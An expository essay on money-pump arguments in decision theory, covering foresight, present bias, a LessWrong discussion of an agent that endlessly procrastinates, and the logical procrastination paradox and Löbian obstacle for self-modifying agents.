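# Money pumps against an agent that cannot foresee its own later choices

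## Money pumps, foresight and not knowing what one will decide

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together leave it with a loss it could have avoided. The pumper offers the trades and keeps what the agent loses. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test whether patterns of preference are rational. If an agent knows as much about the trades as the pumper does and still gives up money for nothing, something seems to be wrong with the preferences that led it to trade. The usual target is an agent whose preferences run in a circle.

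An agent can also have orderly preferences without knowing what it will decide later. It may know the fixed rule it follows but not have worked out what the rule will require next week. Such an agent might put off a job today because it expects to do it tomorrow, and then reason the same way tomorrow. Whether someone running a money pump could profit from this depends partly on what the agent can foresee and partly on why it fails to foresee the rest.

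### The three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor. A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each of those pairs the better title outweighs $500. She also prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the title. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She now has the contract she began with and is $60 poorer, and the dean offers her C again.

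Gustafsson holds that the loss counts against the agent's preferences only if she knows the whole series of offers in advance. He also bars the pumper from using knowledge she lacks, since losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

The professor who makes all three swaps treats each one as if it were the only choice she would face, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent with foresight correctly predicts its own later choices and uses those predictions to choose now. The standard method is backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first. Suppose the professor has foresight, and the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she refuses one. At the last offer, she would hold B, be $40 down, and pay $20 more for A. So when the dean offers B for C, she is in effect choosing between C at a cost of $20 and A at a cost of $60.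 She prefers C to A, so she keeps C. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between A for nothing and C for $20, and she takes C. She pays only once, for a contract she prefers to the one she had, so the dean has not exploited her.

The foresight reply often takes a simpler form, which Tom Dougherty summarizes in *A Deluxe Money Pump*: the agent may see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade at all. Whether backward induction supports that depends on the number of offers. If the dean makes the fourth offer hinted at, a swap of A for C for another $20, the professor would accept it and finish with C, $80 down. Foreseeing this, she would turn down the earlier swap of B for A, because she prefers B at a cost of $40 to C at a cost of $80. She would therefore accept the swap of C for B that comes before it. The opening offer is then a choice between A for nothing and B for $40, and she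 refuses it and keeps her money.

### Pumps that work on agents with foresight

A more persistent pumper can get round this defence. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pumper who repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. Backward induction now leads an agent with circular preferences to make all three swaps and pay for what it had at the start. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gives a shorter scheme. The pumper first invites the agent to pay a small sum to keep A, with no further offers. If the agent declines, he offers B for A, and if it declines again, C for A. The agent would accept C at the last offer, so at the offer before that it would take B, which it prefers to C. At the start, it is therefore choosing between B and A at a small cost, and it pays to keep A. It could have kept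 A for nothing by declining all three times. With a longer series of the same kind, the pumper can extract more than a million dollars, provided the agent will always pay one more cent to move to the option it prefers.

Critics of these schemes question backward induction. To decide what to do now, the agent works out what it would do at every later point, including points that it could reach only by choosing irrationally. The method assumes that the agent would choose rationally there and would still trust itself to do so afterwards. But an agent that has just acted irrationally has some evidence that it will do so again. This objection is serious for the pump with repeated offers. In the shorter scheme, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and trusts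 itself to do so, at points it can reach by rational choices alone. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, rely on the same assumption to pump agents who dislike betting on events whose chances they do not know. So the case against circular preferences no longer depends on the most contested form of backward induction, though it still depends on the agent being able to predict its own rational choices.

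An agent could also avoid exploitation by deciding everything at once. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that a logically competent agent can be exploited only if it decides issues one by one. If the professor could make a single binding choice covering all the dean's offers, she would never choose to pay $60 for her own contract. Rabinowicz concedes that this is hard over time, because an agent's self-control may not extend far enough into the future.

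### Knowing a rule without knowing its output

Someone can read and understand a short computer program that calculates the trillionth decimal digit of pi and still not know which digit it will print. She has all the facts that determine the answer, but until she runs the program or does the calculation by hand, she might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a one in ten chance. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

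An agent can know its own decision rule completely without knowing which action the rule will select. Suppose the rule is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and it selects whichever action has the best expected result given what the agent will do later. To work out today's choice, the agent has to know tomorrow's, which depends on the choice the day after. If there is a last day, the agent can start there and work backwards, a method called backward induction, but the calculation may take more time than the agent has. If there is no last day, backward induction has no starting point.

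Logical uncertainty about one's own choices is easy to confuse with other kinds of ignorance about oneself. A woman might not know whether she will cycle to work tomorrow for any of three reasons. She may cycle only in dry weather and not know whether it will rain. In that case she is uncertain about the world, and a weather forecast would help. Or she may want to cycle now but suspect that at seven in the morning she will want to stay in bed. In that case her preferences may change, and a forecast would not help, but committing herself in advance might, for example by selling her bus pass. Or she may know the weather and have steady preferences, but not yet have made the complicated comparison of routes and times that her choice depends on. Only this last case is logical uncertainty, and she can resolve it by finishing the comparison.

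The usual money-pump arguments don't cover an agent that cannot foresee its own later choices. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz considers an agent who is logically and mathematically competent and a bookie who knows no more than she does. A pumper who has run a program that computes a digit of pi can win bets against someone who has only read the program, and nobody would call that person's preferences irrational for losing. The case is less clear when the program is the agent's own decision rule. The pumper may have no extra facts and may only have calculated further. One can say that he has an unfair advantage, as an insider would, or that the agent had everything it needed to protect itself. Much of the disagreement over whether deferral is exploitable is about which of these descriptions is right.

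More calculation does not always make a choice predictable. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next and is right 99% of the time. Bob is a rebel. If someone gives a probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he does not do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. Bob's rule is deterministic, and the machine can predict him well as long as he does not see the prediction. Once the researchers show it to him, no prediction the machine makes will come true. Askell compares this with the halting problem in computer science, where it has been proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Bob's case differs from ordinary logical uncertainty, where a correct answer exists and enough work would find it. An agent that predicts its own choice and then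 acts on the prediction faces a similar problem, because its forecast also affects what it is forecasting.

### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Economists have closely studied the problem of the cyclist who will want to stay in bed. They call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it ranks the same future options differently at different times without new information. Whether an agent does this depends on how it discounts the future, that is, how much less it values a benefit because it comes later.

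An agent that discounts exponentially reduces a future value by the same factor for each period of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.99 a day, and the choice is between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0 the agent values the $100 at 100 × 0.99³⁰, or about $73.97, and the $110 at 110 × 0.99³¹, or about $80.55, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 it still prefers to wait, because the $100 is worth $100 and the $110 is worth 110 × 0.99, or $108.90. The ratio between the two values is the same on both dates, so exponential discounting by itself never reverses a preference.

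Present bias gives what happens now extra weight relative to everything later. In the simplest model, the agent multiplies the value of all later periods by an extra factor, beta, which is below 1. Suppose beta is 0.8. On day 0 both payments lie in the future, so beta applies to both, and they are worth about $59.18 and $64.44. The agent prefers the $110. On day 30 the $100 is available at once, so beta no longer applies to it, while the $110 is worth only 0.8 × 0.99 × 110, or $87.12. The agent now prefers the $100, although only the date has changed.

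The agent's loss depends on whether it foresees the reversal. A naive agent expects its later selves to carry out its present plan, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts what they will choose and plans around it. Suppose a naive agent with these numbers holds a right to $100 on day 30. On day 0 the pumper offers to replace it with a right to $110 on day 31 for an immediate fee of $2. The agent values the swap at about $5.26, so it pays. On day 30 the pumper offers to hand over the original $100 immediately in exchange for the next day's $110 and a fee of $5. The agent accepts because it would have $95 now, and it values the next day's $110 at only $87.12. It ends up with the $100 it started with a right to, minus $7 in fees. A sophisticated agent would foresee on day 0 that it would swap back, so it would refuse the first offer.

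A sophisticated agent can also be made to lose money. Suppose it has the right to $110 on day 31. The pumper announces that on day 30 he will offer $95 in cash for that right, but that he will drop the plan if the agent pays him $2 today. The agent predicts that it would take the $95, which on day 0 it values at about $56.22. Paying the $2 leaves it with something worth about $62.44, so it pays. It could have kept the $110 without paying by refusing the cash on day 30. This scheme has the same structure as the one that Elga and Gustafsson use against sophisticated agents, with the passage of time in place of new evidence. In their version, the agent knows that its preference will reverse whichever way a certain question turns out, and it pays a small penalty to avoid choosing after it learns the answer. They have a separate pump for naive agents, who trade away what they hold and later trade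 back for something slightly worse.

These losses are weaker evidence of irrationality than the professor's $60. Gustafsson holds an agent's preferences fixed throughout each of his pumps because two players with different preferences can each choose rationally and still reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached together, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent whose earlier and later selves want the same things does not have this excuse. But the selves of a present-biased agent want different things on day 0 and day 30, so a defender could say that the pumper is profiting from a conflict between two parties, each of them reasonable given what it wants.

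An agent that puts work off because it has misjudged its own rule behaves much like a naive agent, since both wrongly expect to do the work later. But the agent that misjudges its rule can make this mistake even if its preferences never change.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

All of this assumes that an agent can have beliefs about what it will choose. Some philosophers deny that it can while it is still deliberating, and their slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak thesis, on which the agent cannot give any of its present options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, on which it cannot give them any probability at all. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi.

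Spohn's argument starts from the idea that the odds at which a person will bet reveal the probability they assign. Suppose an agent would rather do B than A, but would switch to A for a net gain of more than $4. A bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if the agent does A offers a net gain of $5, so the agent takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds but a net gain of only $2, so the agent declines it. Its willingness to bet on its own action depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so no odds express how likely it thinks the action is. Spohn adds that such a probability would be useless anyway, because the agent will choose the action it likes most.

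Levi reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He holds that an action is not a real option if the agent is certain it will not perform it. He argues that if an agent did assign probabilities to its options, it would have to give every inferior option a probability of zero to bet consistently. Only the best options would then remain open, so the principles of rational choice would not rule out any of them.

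Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's agent takes the $10 bet only because it is certain that it will then do what is best for it, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty. One can repair the argument by letting the agent think this merely probable, but the repaired version would also rule out probabilities for actions next month or next year, which few people would accept. He concludes instead that an offer to bet on one's own action changes one's reasons for acting, so betting odds measure belief badly in such cases. The agent can still have the belief, and it can be useful, since an agent may sensibly spend less thought on an option it is unlikely to choose. Levi answered in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, where he stood by the slogan but rejected the weak thesis as Rabinowicz had worded it. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek opposed the thesis and rebutted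 many of the main arguments for it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the disagreement is often about terminology. On their account, the thesis holds if one defines degrees of belief through betting, but it fails in a trivial extension of the same model.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, looks at cases where prediction and decision are compatible. I use evidence to answer whether I will go for a walk, and reasons for and against walking to answer whether to go. A close friend may convince me that I will decide to adopt a child while I am still weighing the reasons, and I can be confident in her forecast and still make the decision. Problems arise when people predict that they will not do what they want to do. Professor Procrastinate, a stock figure in this literature, has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he will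 not write it. Hieronymi thinks he would do better to decline the invitation than to make another firm resolution. A sophisticated agent plans this way, and she regards the need to do so as an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

Most defenders of the thesis apply it only to the choice at hand, whereas foresight concerns later choices. Levi allows that an agent at one stage may assign probabilities to what it will choose at the next. But Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis also applies to any future action whose probability depends on what the agent does now. It therefore applies to an agent that uses the same deterministic procedure on the same problem every morning, because the procedure selects the same action tomorrow as today. Such an agent cannot form a view about tomorrow's decision while leaving today's open. If it expects to do the work tomorrow but leave it undone today,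 it is mistaken about its own procedure.

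## An agent that always puts the work off

In a January 2011 LessWrong post, *Working hurts less than procrastinating, we fear the twinge of starting*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that being in the middle of a job usually hurts less than being in the middle of putting it off. He thought procrastinators flinch from the brief discomfort of stopping what they are doing and making themselves begin. He blamed hyperbolic discounting, which means weighting costs and benefits in inverse proportion to how far away they are, so that a twinge a few seconds away can outweigh a longer discomfort minutes away. Like present bias, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as the moment of choice gets closer.

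In a comment under the post, Clippy, an account written in the character of a machine that wants paperclips, argued that procrastination can be inconsistent even if no preference reverses. Suppose an agent thinks it best to put the work off today, and nothing relevant to the decision changes. Then it will also think it best to put the work off tomorrow and every day after that. Unless it thinks it best never to do the work, it is making a mistake today, and Clippy claimed that someone could exploit the mistake.

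Adelene Dawner replied that people are complicated and that the factors they consider relevant change all the time, sometimes from moment to moment. Clippy answered that people change their minds less often than they think, and that irregular changes would be exploitable too. Another commenter, Gwern, objected that hyperbolic discounting is easy to exploit because it reverses preferences, while exponential discounting is not. He later softened the claim about exponential discounting to "not so easily exploited". In response, Clippy described an agent that discounts exponentially and never gets round to working.

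### Clippy's agent

This agent's behavior depends on three quantities: T, the change in the time available for the work; k, the factor by which the expected value of having the work done grows when the agent moves to the next period; and W, the disutility of the work to the agent. Clippy says that a k above 1 corresponds to exponential discounting. If k is 1.01 and a period is one day, a finished job is worth 1% more to the agent when it is a day closer, so each day of delay multiplies its value by about 0.99.

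The three quantities are the same every day, so a deterministic agent that puts the work off once will always put it off. But Clippy does not say why the agent would put the work off the first time. The description gives no starting value for the finished work and no formula for combining the three quantities.

Suppose the job is painting a house. The agent values the painted house at $3,000 and counts the effort as a cost of $2,000. If it discounts both by a factor of 0.99 a day, painting is worth $1,000 to it today, $990 tomorrow, and $980.10 the day after, so it does best to paint today. If the effort outweighed the value of the painted house, painting would be a loss on any day, and the agent would do best never to paint. So if the job never changes and the agent discounts everything about it at the same exponential rate, it has no reason to put off a job worth doing.

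Something else has to make waiting attractive, and a deadline could do so. Suppose a customer will pay the agent $3,000 on day 30 if it has painted the house by then. The payment comes on the same date whenever the agent does the work, but on day 0 the agent counts effort on day 30 as a cost of only about $1,479. The agent sensibly waits and paints on the last day. One commenter made this point against Clippy, writing that the approach of a deadline "changes things a lot". A reward that grows for as long as the agent waits could also make waiting attractive, but it raises other problems.

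A third possibility seems closer to what the commenters had in mind. Suppose the agent does not care when it finishes the house, as long as it does finish. The $3,000 then stays the same for every date, but the effort still counts for 1% less with each day of delay. Painting today is worth $1,000, painting tomorrow is worth $1,020, and painting in 100 days is worth about $2,268. Never painting is worth nothing. On any day, the agent gains $20 by waiting until the next day, but if it waits every day, it never paints the house and gets nothing.

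This agent never ranks the same options differently at different times, although Clippy called its fault a dynamic inconsistency. On day 5, just as on day 0, it would rather paint on day 6 than on day 5. Its problem is that for every day it could choose, it would rather paint the day after. If it has only compared today with tomorrow, it may also falsely believe that it will paint tomorrow.

### Paying in advance for tomorrow's work

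A commenter called Perplexed asked how an unfriendly agent would exploit the inconsistency. Clippy answered in general terms that a pumper should sell the agent things that favour working now whenever it decides to work now, and make the opposite trade whenever it decides to work later. Perplexed replied that this would fail against an agent that keeps putting off washing its car. A pumper could buy the agent's bucket and chamois leather, planning to sell them back at a profit when the agent decides to start, but the agent never does, so the pumper makes only one trade and is left with the goods. Perplexed also doubted that the agent would ever regret not working, because it would go on enjoying the feeling of intending to.

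Clippy conceded that inconsistent preferences do not guarantee a practical way to take someone's money, but said that discussions of rationality often assume they do. The example was the Allais problem, in which many people prefer a certain prize to a slightly risky larger one but switch when both prizes become much less likely. Yudkowsky had described a money pump for such people, which Clippy said would work only in very contrived circumstances. Philosophers often accept such contrived circumstances, because a test of rationality does not require anyone to carry out the scheme. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, for example, Ahmed (2018) examines the argument that people may care less about their distant future because less of them will be around to have it. He argues that the standard version can only justify a form of discounting that is irrational because it is exploitable.

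Will Sawin thought there was always a way to exploit an agent like Clippy, and he sketched two pumps. The first is for an agent that does not realize it will keep putting the work off. If the agent pays him now, the pumper offers to give it tools when it needs them, or money when it works.

Suppose the pumper sells the agent, a house painter, a prepaid contract that pays $10 if the agent paints tomorrow. The agent is 90% sure that it will, so it values the contract at 0.9 × $10, or $9, ignoring one day's discounting. It would gladly buy for less than $9 and is indifferent at $9, so suppose it pays $9. The next morning, it compares painting that day with painting the day after, finds that waiting is worth $20 more, and puts the job off. The contract pays nothing, and the pumper offers the same contract for the following day. If the agent never learns from its mistakes, it loses $900 in 100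 days.

A bet on one's own action can change one's reasons for acting, so the pumper has to keep the payment on the prepaid contract too small to outweigh the agent's reason for waiting. With the $10 contract in hand, painting is worth $1,010 to the agent and waiting is worth $1,020, so it waits. If the contract paid $30, painting would be worth $1,030, and the agent would paint. At the same odds, the pumper would have sold the contract for $27, so he would lose $3.

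He also needs a better estimate than the agent's. If he agrees that there is a 90% chance it will paint, he expects to break even at $9. At first he can get a better estimate only by working out what the agent's procedure will choose, which the agent has not done. After a few weeks he can base his estimate on the fact that the agent has not painted once. The agent has seen this too, so it would be harder to blame its later losses on his having better information.

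The agent could know the whole series of offers in advance and still lose money this way, because its mistake is about its own later choices. The prepaid contract is therefore good evidence that an agent with false expectations about itself can lose money. It is weaker evidence against the agent's preferences, because an agent with the same preferences and an accurate forecast would not buy the contract.

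### Paying to get out of a contract

Sawin's second pump is for an agent that knows it tends to put work off. The pumper offers to help by selling the agent a contract that requires it to pay him if it doesn't do the work. When the time comes, he offers to release it from the contract for a smaller payment.

Perplexed pointed out that Sawin's approach works on a hyperbolic discounter, who wants to work tomorrow but will not want to when tomorrow comes. Suppose that on Monday such an agent wants to paint on Tuesday, but knows that on Tuesday it would pay up to $20 to put the job off for another day. The pumper offers a contract with a $30 penalty if it does not paint on Tuesday. The agent signs because it expects a penalty larger than $20 to make it paint. On Tuesday the pumper offers to cancel the contract for $15. The agent would rather pay $15 than paint, so it accepts. It has now lost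 $15 without painting, and it wants to make sure that it paints on Wednesday. If it signs and cancels a new contract every day, it loses $1,500 in 100 days.

This pump fails if the agent also foresees the release. On Monday it then predicts that it will not paint whether or not it signs, and that if it signs, it will pay $15 on Tuesday to be released. So it refuses to sign. The pump works only on an agent with partial foresight, which predicts that it will be reluctant to paint but not that it will pay to escape the contract. If the pumper has concealed his plan to offer a release, it is fair to say that the agent lost because it lacked information that he had.

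The agent might still buy a contract that nobody can cancel cheaply. Suppose the pumper cannot release the agent for less than the full $30. On Tuesday, avoiding the job would cost more than it is worth to the agent, so the agent paints and gets what it wanted on Monday. The pumper collects no penalty, though he might have charged a fee for the contract. If he could sell the agent a cheap enough release, he could profit from its procrastination, and the contract would no longer prevent it.

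A commenter called simplicio described a home-made version of the firm contract in the same thread. He suggested giving a trustworthy friend an envelope of money to keep if one fails to do what one planned. The friend should be hard to talk out of keeping it. He reported two months of regular exercise so far. Messy Matters' *How To Do What You Want* describes a contract with higher stakes from the same year. Its author agreed to pay $5,000 to two buyers, David Yang and David Reiley, unless he met several conditions, including spending at least two hours a week on the blog until May. In June he reported that he had kept the money. Both successes are self-reported, and neither account shows what would have happened without the contract. But they do show that the holder of a penalty contract can end up collecting nothing.

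### An agent that knows it will not work tomorrow

Perplexed's main objection was that Sawin had addressed the wrong agent. Perplexed described Clippy's agent as one that does not want to work today and knows that it will not want to work tomorrow, but still claims to want to work someday, though it cannot say when. If such an agent is certain that it will not paint tomorrow, the prepaid contract that pays $10 if it does is worth nothing to it.

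It would not help the pumper much to leave out the date and offer a contract that pays $10 on whatever day the agent paints. Suppose the agent is sure that it will not paint on any of the next 1,000 days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, $10 paid after 1,000 days is worth less than a twentieth of a cent today. The agent can rule out any number of days in the same way, so it will not pay any positive price for the contract.

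The penalty contract fails for a different reason. Sawin's second pump requires an agent that wants to make itself work on a particular day, tomorrow. The house painter has no such day, because whichever day the contract names, it would rather paint the day after. It would welcome a binding contract if it realized that it would otherwise never paint, but realizing this would also give it a reason to paint today.

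Perplexed agreed that something was wrong with the agent's thinking. It wants to work someday, but it cannot infer that there is a day, finitely many days from now, on which it will want to work. Paul Christiano compared this with a gap in formal arithmetic and thought the comparison strongly suggested that nobody could exploit the flaw. Sawin conceded that he had been wrong. He now doubted that "I want to work someday" should count as a description of anyone's desires, since it does not determine how the person would respond to any choice. If it did, he thought, one could construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts even though together they guarantee a loss.

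He may have conceded too much, because wanting to do something someday can affect what a person will pay for. Suppose the house painter needs a permit, and the pumper can cancel it for good. Each morning the pumper demands $1 to keep it valid for another day. If the permit lapses today, the agent has to choose between painting now, which is worth $1,000, and never painting, which is worth nothing. The agent pays the $1 so it can keep waiting for a later day that it thinks will be worth more, even though it knows it will not paint tomorrow. After 100 days it has spent $100 on a permit it will never use.

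This pump works only if the agent expects to paint eventually even though it has ruled out every particular day. If it only wished it would paint someday, it would have no reason to pay for the permit. It would also refuse if it discounted the value of the painted house, because once it had ruled out painting in the next 1,000 days, painting after that would be worth less than five cents to it today. So Perplexed was right about Sawin's two contracts, but knowing that it will not work tomorrow does not protect an agent against every pump. The agent may also need to see that ruling out every particular day means it will never work.

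Clippy replied that the answer depends on the agent's computational abilities. The original description left out whether the agent realizes that its decision procedure will give the same answer tomorrow as today. If the agent works out that it will put the work off forever, it will see that this is a bad result and look for a better procedure. If it cannot resolve its logical uncertainty about tomorrow's choice, it is vulnerable to Sawin's pump.

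Not every uncertain agent loses money. The pumper needs one that overestimates its chance of working, and how much he can take depends on the size of the error. An agent that had not worked out tomorrow's choice, but gave itself only a 5% chance of painting, would pay at most 50 cents for the $10 contract. It could still lose $50 in 100 days if it never revised its estimate, but the pumper would have far less to gain. An agent that learned from its failed predictions would lose less over time.

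### Buying and selling the tools

Clippy had not considered Sawin's first pump, because the agent Clippy originally had in mind knows that its procedure will give the same answer tomorrow. Clippy thought that even this agent could be exploited in theory, because it would sometimes conclude that it ought to work and sometimes that it ought not to. The pumper could profit from these changes if they were statistically predictable. But Clippy added that the agent would need "some source of randomness", which the original description had left out.

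Clippy did not explain why the agent's decision would vary. The agent might be torn between two arguments. If it puts the work off today, it will always put it off, so it ought to work today. But if it is the kind of agent that decides to work, it will also decide to work tomorrow, so it can wait. If it stopped thinking at a random point, it might decide to work on some days and not on others. Random changes in mood or in the difficulty of the job could have the same effect, and one commenter had already pointed out that some variation of this kind was inevitable.

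Suppose the agent buys painting tools from the pumper for $10 whenever it means to work and has no tools, and sells them back for $6 whenever it has tools and does not mean to work. It loses $4 each time it does both. Assume that it starts without tools and that each day it is equally likely to mean to work or not, independently of other days. It then sells the tools back whenever it means to work one day and not the next. A hundred days contain 99 pairs of consecutive days, and each pair has a one in four chance of fitting this pattern. On average, the agent sells the tools back 24.75 times and loses $99.

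The loss depends on how often the agent changes its mind. If it means to work with probability p each day, independently of the other days, the expected number of sales is 99 × p × (1 − p). When p is 0.9, the agent makes about nine sales and loses about $36. When p is 0 or 1, there are no sales, which is why the pump cannot work on a deterministic agent whose situation never changes. The agent loses less if its intentions tend to persist. If it means to work on half the days but has only a one in ten chance of changing its mind from one day to the next, it loses about $20.

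The pumper can wait until the agent has reached each verdict and then offer to buy or sell, so he does not need to predict the verdicts or know more about the agent's procedure than the agent does. In this respect his pump is fairer than the prepaid contract, which profits him only if his estimate is better than the agent's.

Besides a varying verdict, the pump requires the agent to ignore, each time it decides not to work, the chance that it will decide differently the next day. An agent that merely puts the job off until tomorrow would be foolish to sell its tools today for $6 and buy them back tomorrow for $10. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, selling for $6 makes sense only if the agent does not expect to need the tools for at least 51 days. An agent that knew its verdict each day was a coin toss would keep them. The next day, the tools would either save it $10 or sell for $6, which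 averages $8, or $7.92 after a day's discounting. The agent would therefore buy the tools once and never sell them for $6.

The pump also ends once the agent paints the house, because it then no longer needs the tools. Suppose the agent starts painting as soon as it means to. If it has no tools, it buys them once and uses them. If it already has tools, it can lose at most $4, by selling them on a day when it does not mean to work and buying them back on the day it paints. To lose $99, the agent must be able to go 100 days without finishing, either because its verdict can reverse before it starts or because the job recurs.

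Suppose the verdict can reverse, and the agent starts painting only after meaning to work on two days in a row. If the verdict is equally likely to go either way each day, the agent sells the tools back once on average before it paints, and loses $4. If it needs five days in a row, it sells them back 15 times on average and loses $60. A recurring job, such as washing a car, lets the pumper continue indefinitely even if the agent acts on every decision to work, though that agent washes the car on about half the days as well as overpaying for its bucket.

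In the same comment thread, Yoav Ravid suggested flipping a coin whenever he notices that he is procrastinating. He would stop procrastinating if it came up heads, and could carry on without guilt if it came up tails. Someone who always obeyed a fair coin would need two flips on average to start, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of not having started after ten. The coin makes the decision vary, as Clippy's pump requires, but someone who starts working as soon as it comes up heads gives the pumper little time to trade. The coin is hard to obey, though, because when it comes up heads, the house painter still thinks that it would gain $20 by waiting until tomorrow.

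## A button that every agent leaves to its successor

The procrastination paradox in logic closely resembles the case of the house painter who rules out painting on every particular day but still expects to paint someday. It replaces the painter's successive days with separate agents, one for each time step, and painting the house with pressing a button. The time steps go on forever. An agent gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise.

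Every agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it. This rule looks safe because an agent that presses is sure to get its payoff of 1, and an agent with a proof that a later one will press seems sure to get it too. Pressing carries no penalty here, so an agent that leaves the button alone gains nothing by doing so and only believes that it loses nothing.

### How the button goes unpressed

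The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or, following the rule, have proved that a later agent will. The first agent trusts the second agent's proofs, so it concludes that someone after it will press in either case. Having proved this, it leaves the button alone. But every later agent can reason the same way about its successor, so nobody ever presses, and every agent gets 0 after proving that it would get 1.

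The faulty step is trusting the next agent's proofs. If the second agent's proofs were reliable, the rest of the argument would follow. But the second agent's proof relies on trusting the third agent's proofs, which rely on trusting the fourth's, and so on without end. No proof in the chain rests on an agent that actually presses the button. A computer program has the same fault if it works out the answer for each number from the answer for the next one, and never reaches a number whose answer it can find directly.

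The fault is easiest to see if all the agents run the same program and use the same proof system. Then either all of them press or none do, so "a later agent will press" is true exactly when "I will press" is true. Each agent therefore presses unless it can prove that it will press. If such a proof existed, the agent would find it and leave the button alone, making the proof's conclusion false. So an agent whose system proves only true statements will find no proof and will press. If the agents all leave the button alone, their system must prove something false.

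Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reached the paradox while studying machines that rewrite their own programs. Their machine makes a change only if it can prove that the result will do at least as well as a default plan. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, prevents the machine from trusting every proof that its later versions find in the same formal system. If a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that can prove that conditional for every statement can therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

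Agents that use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, do press the button. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the first agent cannot complete its argument. But for the same reason, a machine that uses ZFC cannot justify some obviously safe changes to itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe this obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. They warn that anyone who removes the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

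### A separate theory for each agent

Löb's theorem is about a system that proves its own soundness, which is the claim that it proves only true statements. The agents could try to get round the theorem by each using a different system, with each system proving the next one sound. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of systems that all extend Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If each system in such a series proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which means they are true only of number systems that contain extra numbers besides the ordinary ones.

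The button shows why if each agent uses one theory from the series. Each agent can then prove that the next agent's proofs are reliable, so it can complete the argument above and prove that someone presses at some later step. But no agent presses at any ordinary numbered step, so every theory in the series proves something false about the ordinary numbers. The proof also assumes that arithmetic can define the series, which is true of any series that a computer could generate.

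Yudkowsky's note belongs to a collection written up around a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, but most of the work in the collection dates from earlier MIRI workshops. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), several of the results also built on research by Paul Christiano and others between workshops. In the 2011 exchange, Christiano had compared the deferring agent with a gap in arithmetic.

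Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that an earlier series by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which each theory proves the next one sound, is consistent but unsound. An agent that reasons with such theories could therefore check its reasoning forever without finding a contradiction and still be wrong about the button.

### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

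A model of a set of axioms is a collection of objects for which all the axioms are true. The ordinary numbers are the standard model of Peano arithmetic, and mathematicians wrote the axioms to describe them. The axioms rule out some additions to these numbers. The introductory dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* gives the example of a loop of three extra numbers, where B comes after A, C after B, and A after C. Each would equal itself plus three. The axioms exclude this loop because they include a general rule of induction, which can be used to prove that no number equals itself plus three.

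But the axioms do not exclude an extra number that is larger than every ordinary one. Suppose we add a new name, c, and an endless list of claims about it: c is not 0, c is not 1, c is not 2, and so on. Any finite selection from this list is consistent with the axioms. If the largest number in the selection is 500, c could be 501. A proof of a contradiction would have finitely many steps, so it could use only finitely many of the claims, and no finite selection leads to a contradiction. The whole list is therefore consistent with the axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of statements in this kind of logic has a model. So there is a model in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and c is not any ordinary number.

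In this model, the ordinary numbers come first. Every number except 0 has one just before it, so c has neighbors on both sides: c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2. Counting up from 0 never reaches any of these, and counting down from c never reaches an ordinary number. Twice c is larger than any number you can reach by repeatedly adding 1 to c.

We can't add an axiom that every number is ordinary, because no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in such a model. If one did, the rule of induction would apply to it. Zero is ordinary, and the number after an ordinary number is ordinary, so every number would be ordinary, including c.

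*A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024), a blog post, describes a consistent theory whose theorems are much like the house painter's beliefs. The theory proves that some number encodes a proof that 0 = 1. It also proves, for each ordinary number, that this number does not encode such a proof. These theorems are consistent because the number that encodes the proof in the theory's models is nonstandard. The "proof" therefore has a nonstandard length and isn't really a proof.

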